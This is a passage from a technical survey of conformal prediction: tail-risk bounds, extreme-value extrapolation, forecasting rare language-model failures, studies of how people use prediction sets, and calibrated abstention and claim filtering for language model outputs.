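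Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, bound all of these quantities at once. They use n observed losses to calculate a lower limit on the share of cases at or below each loss level. For any distribution, these limits hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, so they give an upper bound on any quantile or average of quantiles. In a test on recognising objects in photographs, the threshold with the lowest bound on average loss had bounds of 0.088 on the average and 0.472 on the average of the worst losses. The threshold with the lowest bound on the average of the worst losses had bounds of 0.107 and 0.453.

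The method still cannot give an informative bound on very rare losses. With n observed cases, at least about 3/n of the distribution could lie above the largest observed loss at 95% confidence, and the method has to assign the maximum possible loss to that share. With 1,000 cases, this share is at least about 0.3%, so the bound on the average of the worst 0.1% of losses is the maximum possible loss.

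Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, applied tail control to toxic text. They sampled 40 answers from a Llama 2 model for each of 10,000 prompts and used an automatic score to discard toxic ones. They set the score's cutoff to keep the average human toxicity rating among the worst prompts below a target. Their main method met the target on test prompts and discarded fewer answers than two more conservative alternatives, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without limit, while the alternatives have guarantees for finite samples. The "human" ratings came from a second automatic scorer, and the most extreme group they considered was the worst tenth, which is far more common than a catastrophe.

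*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) extends control of the average of the worst losses to data that change over time or that an adversary chooses. It describes this as fundamentally difficult because the events that determine that average are the ones users observe least often.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest error

A user with too few cases can estimate how likely larger errors are by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution. *Extreme value theory* supplies such shapes. Under mild conditions, the scores S above a high cutoff u approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

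P(S > s) ≈ P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, very large scores are relatively common. If it is zero, the formula gives an exponential decline, and if it is negative, the scores have a maximum.

Suppose 50 of a forecaster's 1,000 calibration errors exceed 3 degrees, σ is 0.5, and α is 0.0001. Ordinary conformal prediction returns an infinite interval. The formula gives a threshold of 4.8 degrees if ξ is −0.2, 6.1 if ξ is 0, and 9.2 if ξ is 0.2. With only 50 errors above 3 degrees, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so the data alone leave the threshold very uncertain.

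*Extreme Conformal Prediction* accounts for error in estimating the threshold by using the upper end of a confidence interval. The interval is built for the score that a new case exceeds with probability α/2, and it misses that score with probability at most α/2. Together, these give a new case at most an α chance of exceeding the threshold. But the interval achieves its stated confidence only if the assumed tail shape is accurate enough.

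In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and error rates as low as one in 100,000, the most cautious version reached the target coverage in every scenario when the underlying model was perfect. With a realistic neural network, it fell slightly short in one scenario. Using the estimated quantile without a confidence interval often gave too little coverage. With 1,000 cases and the smallest error rate, the cautious calculation failed numerically in 85% of repetitions, though changing the cutoff slightly often fixed it.

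The paper also reports forecasts of the flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of daily data for calibration and 38 years for testing. At 99.99% coverage, ordinary conformal intervals were infinite, while those from the new method were finite and met the target for every forecasting model. This is weak evidence about such a small error rate, because only 1.4 misses were expected in the test period. If the true error rate were twice the target, there would be a 6% chance of no misses. The researchers also left out data after 1999 because of a major distribution shift.

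Extrapolation gives up the distribution-free guarantee. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* acknowledges this and notes that no method can bound quantiles beyond the data from a finite sample without further assumptions. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) likewise describes the method's coverage as asymptotic.

*Reaching the Tail* (Aadithiyan, 2026), a study of economic forecasts, also found that an extreme-value method failed to close the coverage gap. Choosing a more varied calibration set raised coverage for forecasts six months ahead from 67.8% to 81.4%. Across 200 random calibration sets, the range of the scores explained up to 85% of the variation in coverage, while the number of rare events explained only 2%. A tail formula cannot easily make up for calibration data that lack the conditions in which large errors occur.

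### Forecasting rare language model behaviours

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to predict failures that a small evaluation would not show. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a particular harmful answer, which is useful even if no sampled answer is harmful. They converted p to the score −log(−log p), took the ten highest scores in the evaluation, and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it. They then extended the line to forecast the highest p among many more queries.

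Suppose the highest probability, p, is about 4 in a million among 100 queries and 45 in a million among 1,000. Then −log p falls from 12.5 to 10, a reduction of a fifth. If each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by another fifth, p is about 0.17% among 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, so the tests did not cover users who change their requests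 in response to the model.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind these forecasts. The first is that the straight line continues as far as the deployment requires, which is not exactly true for bell-curve, Pareto or bounded tails. The second is that the evaluation includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million triggers a failure, a deployment of ten billion prompts will contain about 100 such prompts, but an evaluation of a million will probably contain none, so the line will describe only the other prompts.

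In one study, researchers forecast the highest probability, across real user prompts marked as toxic, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. The researchers propose training models to make their tails easier to forecast. This training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and it also improved the forecasts on the toxic prompts. But a model trained this way can still fail on a kind of input missing from both training and evaluation.

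Someone who can generate inputs or answers at will has an alternative to extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities, so nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a billion. Angell and colleagues instead sample harmful answers more often and reweight the results, which matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. These methods measure risk for a specified query or distribution of inputs, so evaluators still need to know what users will send. They also don't help when new cases can't be generated, as with a clinic that has few patients with a rare disease.

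### A modest guarantee as one layer

Supporters of conformal methods can reply that no single component of a safety system has to provide the whole guarantee. The system can use prediction sets to decide when to switch to a slower or safer procedure. Suppose the clinic calibrates for 90% coverage among patients with the dangerous disease and gives a definitive test to everyone whose set includes it. If the sets for 5% of healthy patients also include the disease, the clinic tests about 509 of its 10,000 patients and finds nine of the ten who are ill. This falls far short of a one-in-a-million guarantee, but it is much better than never including the disease and much cheaper than testing everyone.

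Engineers can use the threshold in a similar way. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) notes that in control problems, calibration amounts to choosing a safety margin from past prediction errors. A robot that predicts a person's position to within 30 centimetres can keep at least that much extra distance. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a policy known to be safe to limit the risk of a new one. Chen and colleagues' system declines to answer when every candidate scores above the cutoff.

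Such a fallback has to be safe. A doctor can usually order another test, but a car on a motorway cannot always stop safely. The fallback also must not be used too often. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model could meet any risk target by refusing every request.

Combining layers reduces risk most when they fail independently. If a prediction set misses 1% of dangerous cases and a second check misses 1% of those, only one dangerous case in 10,000 gets through. If both fail on the same cases, 1% still get through. Butler and Finelli identified independence as the key assumption of a similar strategy in software, running several separately written versions of a program. Without that assumption, a user has to test the layers together, and showing a combined failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence again takes about 30,000 dangerous cases without a failure.

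## Do prediction sets help people make better decisions?

A clinic can turn prediction sets into actions with a fixed rule, such as testing everyone whose set includes a dangerous disease. More often, a person looks at the set and decides what to do. The coverage guarantee does not imply that this decision will be better than one made with the model's single best guess, or with no model at all.

### Recht's criticisms

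In 2024 Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued online that coverage guarantees offer little to people making decisions. Jessica Hullman, who studies how people use uncertain information, set out his criticisms and replied to them in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*

Recht first objects that a decision concerns one case, while marginal coverage is an average over many cases. Recht thinks people easily mistake the procedure's success rate for the probability that a particular prediction is right, and no distribution-free method can usefully guarantee coverage for each patient.

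Acting on predictions also tends to break exchangeability, because it changes later outcomes, so the guarantee is weakest where people use the predictions most.

Recht also criticises researchers for valuing guarantees whether or not the intervals are useful. For example, a method can reach 95% coverage with two calibration cases, but only by returning intervals too wide to use.

Recht's last argument is about *recourse*, the ability to correct a mistake. If a doctor can see that a treatment isn't working and change it, the accuracy of the original interval hardly matters. He concludes that in such cases, single predictions followed by corrections are enough for nearly optimal decisions.

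Suppose a model's best guess is right for 80% of rashes, and using the wrong cream delays the right treatment by a week. If doctors treat the best guess first and switch if it fails, the average delay is 0.2 weeks. Now suppose they use prediction sets with 95% coverage instead. Half of patients get sets with several diagnoses and wait a week for a biopsy to identify the right one. The other half are treated immediately for the single diagnosis in their set. If all the sets that miss the true diagnosis are in this second half, the average delay is 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.55 weeks, which is longer than without the prediction sets.

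### The replies

The comparison reverses if mistakes are hard to undo. If a wrong treatment loses 20 weeks instead of one, following the best guess loses an average of 4 weeks per patient, while using the sets loses 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5 weeks.

In a comment on Hullman's post, Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, distinguished between a long sequence of low-stakes decisions and one big decision with little chance to adapt. In the sequence, a procedure can recommend the action with the best expected result and adjust over time. Uncertainty matters much more in the single decision. Gelman gives the example of a candidate whose predicted vote share is 49%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Reporting only that the candidate will lose would be a terrible summary, because the chance of winning is about 37% under a bell curve.

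Gelman's example is a good argument for reporting uncertainty, but not for reporting it as a set. The 90% interval runs from about 44% to 54%, so it shows that either candidate could win but not that one is the favourite.

Hullman accepts the limitations Recht describes but thinks the value of a prediction set depends on the decision and on what the person would otherwise see. Her example is a doctor diagnosing a skin condition with help from a neural network. If the hospital showed only the network's best guess, the doctor might rely on it too heavily. A fixed list of five guesses would be the same length for easy and hard cases. A conformal set grows when the model is less certain, and it might remind a hurried doctor of a condition they had missed, but it might also distract them with conditions that don't apply. Hullman adds that Recht overlooks methods that calibrate separately by label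 or come closer to conditional coverage.

I find neither side's argument decisive without evidence about what people do with the sets.

### A trial with 450 people

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomised trial with three tasks. Participants named objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classified a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. Cresswell and colleagues matched the coverage of the conformal sets to that of the three-label lists, so the two kinds of help differed mainly in set size.

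People given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people given three-label lists. The table expresses this improvement in standard deviations of participants' accuracy.

| Task | Number of labels | Model's best guess correct | Average conformal set size | Improvement over three-label lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
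| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

All three differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.02). People improved by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations compared with having no help. The sets did not consistently make people faster. The researchers departed from their registered plan by using a simpler statistical test and replacing a dataset that contained many non-English sentences.

The benefit was largest when the set contained a single label. A follow-up on the emotions task used a less refined procedure. The average set size rose from 2.49 to 2.77, mostly because there were fewer single-label sets, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

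The three-label lists did not show which label the model rated most probable, whereas a single-label set does. No group in the trial saw only the model's best guess, so the results can't separate the value of expressing uncertainty from the value of learning that guess. On the tasks involving emotions and names, the model's best guess was also more accurate than people with any kind of help, so using the model alone would have been better if only accuracy mattered.

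### Familiar and unfamiliar images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with a model's best guess. They divided 600 people equally among four displays: no help, the model's best guess with its stated probability, its ten best guesses with probabilities, and a conformal set with a 95% target. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. Four images were like the model's training data. The researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to the other twelve, which made them unfamiliar to the model.

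Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the best guess, 64% with ten guesses and 66% with prediction sets. The three kinds of help differed little overall, but they differed more on particular images. Here an image is "hard" if the model gave its true label a low probability.

| Images | Average set size | Best guess | Ten guesses | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
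| Unfamiliar, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy unfamiliar images, the sets hindered people because the best guess was always right, and they had to find it among other labels. On hard unfamiliar images, people did best with the sets, even when they had to search through dozens of labels. But on the images with the largest sets, the sets did not improve on the 52.2% accuracy of people without any help. The other two displays lowered accuracy on those images, probably because people trusted wrong guesses.

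The sets' advantage on hard unfamiliar images came with much better coverage. They contained the true label for 90% of these images, while the ten guesses contained it for 60% of the images with smaller sets and 20% of those with larger ones. The calibration guarantee did not apply to the altered images, but the sets grew enough to keep coverage high. Hullman, who worked on the study, explains in a later post that the team would have had to hand-pick images to make the sets' coverage fall as far as the best guess's accuracy. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people use sets that stay reliable on unfamiliar images, but not when they rely on a stated 95% coverage that is false.

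People can still answer wrongly when the prediction set contains the true label. When people shown prediction sets mislabeled hard, familiar images, the set contained the true label 60% of the time. Some systems avoid part of this problem by letting people choose only from the set. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which this restriction made people more accurate than a free choice among 16 labels. But people then can't choose the true label if the set omits it.

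### What an ideal decision maker would want

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses prediction sets by the value of their information, which is how much a person's expected result improves when they use the information as well as possible. This value depends on the possible actions, how bad each mistake would be and what the person already knows.

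Suppose a doctor can send a patient home, order a test or admit the patient to hospital. The table gives the loss from each action under three possible conditions.

| Action | Cold | Pneumonia | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Order a test | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Admit | 10 | 10 | 15 |

Two patients have the same prediction set, {cold, pneumonia}. The first has a 6% chance of pneumonia and the second has a 50% chance. If they don't have pneumonia, they have a cold. A doctor who knows these probabilities would send the first patient home, with an expected loss of 1.2, and order a test for the second, with an expected loss of 2.5. A doctor who sees only the sets cannot tell the patients apart. Ordering a test for both gives an average loss of 2.28, compared with 1.85 for the doctor who knows the probabilities.

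The set can never be more useful than the probabilities to someone who wants the lowest expected loss, because anyone with the probabilities could work out the set. This requires *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that of the patients the model gives a 6% chance of pneumonia, 6% have it. If the first patient's chance were really 30%, sending that patient home would have an expected loss of 6, and ordering a test only 2.3. A classifier's raw probabilities often have errors like this. Calibration is also an average over many patients, so it doesn't fully answer Recht's first objection either.

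The coverage guarantee doesn't specify how the doctor should use a set. Hullman and colleagues formalise several strategies people might follow. A doctor might, for example, pick the condition in the set they already thought most likely, treat all the listed conditions as equally likely, or prepare for the worst of them. For {cold, pneumonia}, a doctor who already suspected a cold would send the patient home under the first strategy and order a test under the other two. The doctor may also have information the model lacks, such as how the patient looks. That information can improve the decision, but the coverage rate may not hold among patients who look like this one.

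### The case for sets when people avoid risk

Preparing for the worst condition in the set is the right strategy for decision makers who want to optimise their value at risk. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), prove that prediction sets are optimal for these decision makers. In the clinic, a doctor with this goal chooses an action and a limit on the loss for each patient. The limits should be as low as possible on average, while the loss stays within its limit for at least a fraction 1 − α of patients.

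1. Take any prediction sets with coverage of at least 1 − α. For each patient, choose the action whose worst loss within the set is lowest, and use that loss as the limit. The limit holds whenever the set contains the truth.
2. Now take any other way of choosing actions and limits that meets the requirement. For each patient, list the conditions under which the chosen action's loss stays within the limit. These lists are prediction sets with coverage of at least 1 − α.
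3. Applying the worst-case rule to these lists gives limits at least as low as the original ones. So a doctor who uses suitable sets loses nothing.

Under the worst-case rule in the example, a doctor sends the patient home if the set is {cold}, orders a test if it is {cold, pneumonia}, and admits the patient if it includes sepsis. The limits are 0, 3 and 15.

The theorem is a reason to build sets for the decision, even if they aren't the smallest. Once a set includes cold and sepsis, adding pneumonia changes neither the action nor the limit, and it makes the set less likely to leave out the true diagnosis. An ordinary conformal procedure doesn't account for this because its score doesn't depend on the losses.

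The worst-case rule also ignores everything outside the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution that the coverage guarantee allows. The best policy balances the worst loss inside the set against possible losses outside it. Suppose 90% coverage held among patients whose set is {cold}. The expected loss could be as high as 0.1 × 100 = 10 for sending such a patient home, but at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 for ordering a test. The doctor should therefore order a test under this policy, but would send the patient home under the worst-case rule. The paper also gives a method for building sets that suit this policy and keep marginal coverage.

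### Sets with a single answer

The assumption that 90% of patients whose set is {cold} have a cold is doubtful. People often act on single-answer sets and look more closely at the rest, but the marginal coverage guarantee doesn't apply to single-answer sets alone. A commenter on Hullman's post warned that users will expect these sets to be right at least 1 − α of the time, when they may be right much less often.

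For yes-or-no questions, this is unavoidable unless coverage is above the target or some sets are empty. Suppose a clinic classifies 1,000 patients as ill or healthy with exactly 90% coverage, and 600 sets contain one label while 400 contain both. A set with both labels cannot miss, so all 100 misses are among the 600 single answers, and only 83% of those are right. In general, if a share s of the sets have one label and the rest have both, the single answers are right at a rate of

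1 − α/s.

If only 200 patients had single-answer sets, half of those answers would be wrong.

When there are more than two possible labels, larger sets can also miss the correct one, so single-label sets may have higher coverage. For the familiar images in Zhang and colleagues' study, sets with at most one label had 96.1% coverage, slightly above the 95% target. Users can check the coverage of such small sets on labelled test cases.

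### Calibrating for the cases people act on

A user who chooses the selection rule before calibration can fix the problem by calibrating only on cases that the rule would select. The rank proof then works within the selected cases, as it does for any group named in advance. A rule based on set size needs an extra step because set sizes depend on the threshold. The user can split the calibration data in half, use one half to set the threshold that determines which cases are selected, and calibrate again on the selected cases in the other half.

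Sometimes the selection depends on the other new cases. Suppose a clinic reviews the ten patients with the highest predicted risk out of 100 each day. To calibrate for one of these ten, the user keeps only the calibration patients who would have made the top ten in that patient's place, which are those whose predicted risk is above the tenth highest among the other 99. The selected patient is exchangeable with them, so the ordinary threshold computed from them gives the target coverage. If the selection also uses the calibration patients' answers, the user has to repeat this process for each candidate answer of the new patient.

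Recalibrating does not necessarily make single answers reliable. Suppose the new threshold adds the second label to 150 of the clinic's 600 single-answer sets, which corrects 40 of the 100 misses. Coverage among those 600 patients is now 90%, but the 450 sets that still have one label contain the other 60 misses, so those answers are right only 87% of the time.

A clinic that wants single answers to be right 90% of the time can control that rate directly with Learn then Test, the method that tests settings one by one. Here the setting is a confidence cut-off. The clinic acts on the model's best guess when the model's confidence is above the cut-off, and sends everyone else to a doctor. To test a cut-off, the clinic counts the wrong guesses among the calibration cases above it. With 100 such cases, the cut-off passes a single test at 95% confidence if at most four guesses are wrong. If no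 guesses are wrong, 29 cases are enough.

### Choosing between treatments

Selection also causes problems when the doctor's action changes the outcome. Suppose a clinic can give each patient drug A or drug B, and has a prediction set for the patient's recovery under each. Each drug's sets have 90% coverage when patients get the drugs at random. The doctor chooses the drug whose worst predicted outcome is better. A set that wrongly leaves out a bad outcome therefore makes the doctor more likely to choose that drug. At worst, A's sets are too optimistic for a tenth of patients, B's are too optimistic for a different tenth, and all these patients get the drug with the faulty set. The sets then cover only 80% of the outcomes that actually happen.

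The relevant coverage here is *policy-coupled coverage*, the probability that the set contains the outcome of the action the doctor chooses when guided by the sets. If the sets have the required coverage, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad is again optimal for someone who wants protection against every distribution consistent with the guarantee.

Medical records show only what happened under the drug each patient received. If an earlier trial assigned the drugs by coin toss, the clinic can first settle on a rule for choosing drugs, then calibrate on the trial patients who happened to get the drug the rule would have chosen. About half of the patients qualify, and they are exchangeable with new patients treated under the rule. This method partly answers Recht's objection that acting on predictions breaks exchangeability, but it requires a randomised trial or a good model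 of how doctors chose treatments in the past.

### Misreadings in medicine

Even a well-designed set can mislead a doctor who misunderstands the guarantee. Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, lists four mistakes found in medical papers:

- **Treating the guarantee as personal.** A commentary in *Nature Medicine* recommended conformal prediction as a source of personalised measures of uncertainty. The set depends on the patient's data, but the guaranteed coverage rate does not.
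- **Treating the score as a detector of unusual patients.** Some papers describe the score as measuring how strange a new patient is compared with the training data. But a very unusual patient can get a low score, because a model can be confident about inputs unlike its training data.
- **Expecting protection from distribution shift without assumptions.** Methods that allow for shifts still require the user to specify which kinds of shift they should cover.
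- **Dismissing all conformal methods because of the simplest one.** Some critics write as if marginal coverage were the only kind available.

The wording on a screen can encourage people to mistake the average coverage rate for the probability that a particular set contains the right answer. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, participants judging emotions in comments read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels in the set. The same 92% appeared above sets of every size. It would be more accurate to tell participants that the sets contain the right answer for about 92% of comments, and that the rate may differ for sets like the one shown.

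## How are conformal methods applied to language model outputs?

A conformal procedure can score every label on a classifier's fixed list and return those within the threshold, but it cannot score every text a language model could write. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) point out two further difficulties in *Conformal Language Modeling*: many different texts can be acceptable answers to the same prompt, and changing a word or two can make a correct text false.

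Even if someone could compute the prediction set, it would be hard to use. A person who asks for a biography wants one biography, and would have no way to choose among thousands of versions.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary, so ordinary conformal prediction works for the next token. But *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) notes that token coverage doesn't guarantee that a whole answer is correct. If each token's set had 99% coverage and misses were independent, the sets would contain every token of a 100-token reference answer only 37% of the time. Researchers have therefore looked for other things to calibrate.

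### Sets of options

The simplest solution is to give the model a fixed list of options. Calibration then works as it does for any classifier, and the prediction set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − α. Kumar and colleagues used this design for multiple-choice questions in 2023.

Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to planning, where the options are possible next actions. A robot could act when the set contains one action and ask a person when it contains several. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot takes the right action at least 1 − α of the time. But the error rate can exceed α among the cases where the robot acts alone, as it can for the clinic's single-answer sets.

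### Sampling several answers

For free text, Quach and colleagues have the model write one answer after another and calibrate a rule for when to stop. The user must first define an acceptable answer. For chest X-rays, a generated report was acceptable if an automatic labeller gave it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report.

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
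3. Stop if confidence in the set is high enough or the sampling budget has run out. Otherwise, sample again.

Quach and colleagues use Learn then Test to choose the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence, because the probability p that an answer is acceptable is unknown and differs between prompts. If p were known and the same for every answer, and answers were independent, no calibration would be necessary. All k answers would fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so with p = 0.3, seven answers would include an acceptable one 92% of the time.

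The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the set contains at least one acceptable answer for at least a fraction 1 − α of new prompts, though the user still has to work out which answers are acceptable.

A classifier can always reach its coverage target by returning every label, but a language model may never generate an acceptable answer. Quach and colleagues allowed at most 20 samples per prompt. If all 20 are unacceptable for 15% of prompts, no setting of the method can achieve 90% coverage.

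The method was tested on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average error rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, using the model's own probabilities instead of the number of samples to decide when to stop sampling made the sets less than half as large, averaged across target error rates. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) later used the same design for reasoning tasks.

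### Declining to answer

Another option is to return a single answer, or none when the model seems uncertain. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, sample several answers to the same question and ask the model how well they agree. If agreement is below a cut-off, the system replies that it doesn't know.

They give each question a loss of 1 if the system answers wrongly, and 0 if it answers correctly or declines. Raising the cut-off never increases this loss, so conformal risk control applies. The user chooses the lowest cut-off for which

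(number of wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 5%, this is the lowest cut-off at which the system gives at most four wrong answers.

The guarantee limits wrong answers to a share α of all questions, on average over calibration sets. The error rate among the answers the system gives can be much higher. With α = 0.05, a system that answers only 20 of every 100 questions can get five of those 20 wrong. Learn then Test can instead control the error rate among the given answers.

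Agreement also can't reveal an error the model makes every time. Calibration counts such errors, so the guarantee still holds, but the cut-off may have to be so high that the system also declines many questions it would have answered correctly.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro. On a dataset with some long answers, agreement scores let the system decline to answer much less often than scores based on the probability of the text. The two performed similarly on short trivia answers. The long answers were hard to check automatically. A standard measure of word overlap misjudged 45 of 100 answers, compared with four when the model was asked to compare each answer with the reference, using a calibrated threshold.

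### Claim filtering

Mohri and Hashimoto's method removes the claims most likely to be false and returns one text. They connect this to prediction sets through *entailment*. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky".

Let E(y) be the set of all texts that entail y, and let y\* be a reference that the user treats as true, such as a correct answer or the relevant Wikipedia pages. Then

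y is correct exactly when y\* ∈ E(y).

If E(y) covers the reference at least 1 − α of the time, the model's text is correct at least that often. Nobody has to list the contents of E(y). Removing claims from y makes it less specific, which enlarges E(y), just as raising the threshold enlarges an ordinary prediction set. An empty answer makes no claims, so every text entails it and it always counts as correct.

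The algorithm has five steps.

1. Collect the model's answers to n calibration prompts, and split each answer into claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, and have a person check whether the reference entails it.
3. For each answer, find the lowest safe cut-off. This is the lowest value for which every claim scoring above it is true. It equals the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there are no false claims.
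4. Sort the n lowest safe cut-offs and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.
5. For a new answer, keep only the claims that score above this calibrated cut-off, and merge them into a text.

The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, though its value is unknown. This cut-off is exchangeable with the n others, so it is no higher than the calibrated cut-off with probability at least 1 − α. When it is no higher, every remaining claim is true.

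A filtered answer therefore contains no false claims with probability at least 1 − α, on average over calibration sets. This guarantee applies to whole answers and does not limit the number of false claims in an answer that fails. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a version that allows a chosen fraction of the claims to be false, but they found only small gains from it.

### A worked example

Suppose a user has nine calibration biographies, and one of them makes four claims about Abraham Lincoln.

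| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| He was the 16th US president | 0.95 | Yes |
| He was born in Kentucky | 0.80 | Yes |
| He was born in 1811 | 0.45 | No |
| He worked as a lawyer | 0.30 | Yes |

The lowest safe cut-off for this biography is 0.45. Suppose the nine biographies have lowest safe cut-offs of 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85. With α = 0.2, k is 8, so the calibrated cut-off is 0.60.

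The model then writes a biography of Marie Curie with four claims: she was born in Warsaw (0.95), she won two Nobel Prizes (0.90), she studied in Paris (0.55) and she died in Paris (0.40). The filter keeps the first two. It removes the false claim about her death, but also the true one about her studies.

Nine biographies are too few for α below 0.1, so the filter has to return an empty answer, which corresponds to the infinite interval in the weather example. If at least eight of the nine biographies contained no false claims, the cut-off at α = 0.2 would be 0 and the filter would remove almost nothing.

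The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score makes the filter remove many true claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) notes that multiple-choice questions fit the same framework. The filter then removes answer options instead of claims, and the result counts as correct if the right option remains.

### The GPT-4 experiment

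Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. They used 50 prompts from each of three datasets: biographies, questions typed into Google (Natural Questions) and mathematics problems (MATH). For MATH, the claims were steps in the solution. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier checks by crowd workers.

Of the several confidence scores compared, the best came from sampling five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many contained the claim.

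| Dataset | Correct answers before filtering | Correct answers after filtering | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | About half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | About three quarters |
| MATH | 75% | 95% | About 90% for a gain of 15 points |

An answer counts as correct here only if every claim in it is true, which explains the low starting figure for biographies. At the 80% target, the method removed about half of the claims from most biographies, so it did not reach the target just by removing every claim from the difficult ones.

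Mohri and Hashimoto checked the guarantee by splitting each dataset of 50 prompts in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of correct answers closely matched the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points.

GPT-4 also merged the remaining claims into a text. The guarantee holds only if merging neither adds nor removes a claim. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that a model asked to repair filtered text may invent new claims. That paper instead calibrates the distribution the model samples its answers from, so there is no filtered text to repair. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of claims alongside the merged text.

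Other researchers have since applied claim filtering to answers based on retrieved documents, for example in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026).

### Chains of reasoning

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter evaluates each claim separately. This suits biographies, because a reader can understand where Marie Curie was born without knowing about her prizes, but it is less suited to mathematical arguments, where a step may make no sense without the earlier ones.

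*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to find unknown coordinates of points on a line. The model wrote two expressions for the slope and set them equal. The filter removed the second expression but kept the step that used it. Every remaining claim was true, so the answer passed the test, but a reader could no longer follow it.

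They therefore require *coherent factuality*, meaning that each claim must follow from the question, the reference knowledge and the claims before it. Their method represents the answer as a graph with an arrow to each claim from every claim it depends on.

1. Split the answer into claims, and have a language model draw the graph.
2. Give each claim a risk score, based on how rarely it appears in five other answers.
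3. For each possible cut-off, keep the claims with at most that much risk. Then remove any claim that depends, directly or indirectly, on one that is missing.
4. For each calibration problem, find how high the cut-off can go before the filtered answer stops being coherently factual.
5. Use the conformal quantile of these limits to set the cut-off for new problems.

The filtered answer is then coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α. If people judge the filtered calibration answers directly, this guarantee holds even when the graphs are wrong, though bad graphs may make the filter remove more claims than necessary. Labeling takes less work if people check each claim once and the graph is used to work out which filtered answers are coherent, but the guarantee then depends on the graphs being right.

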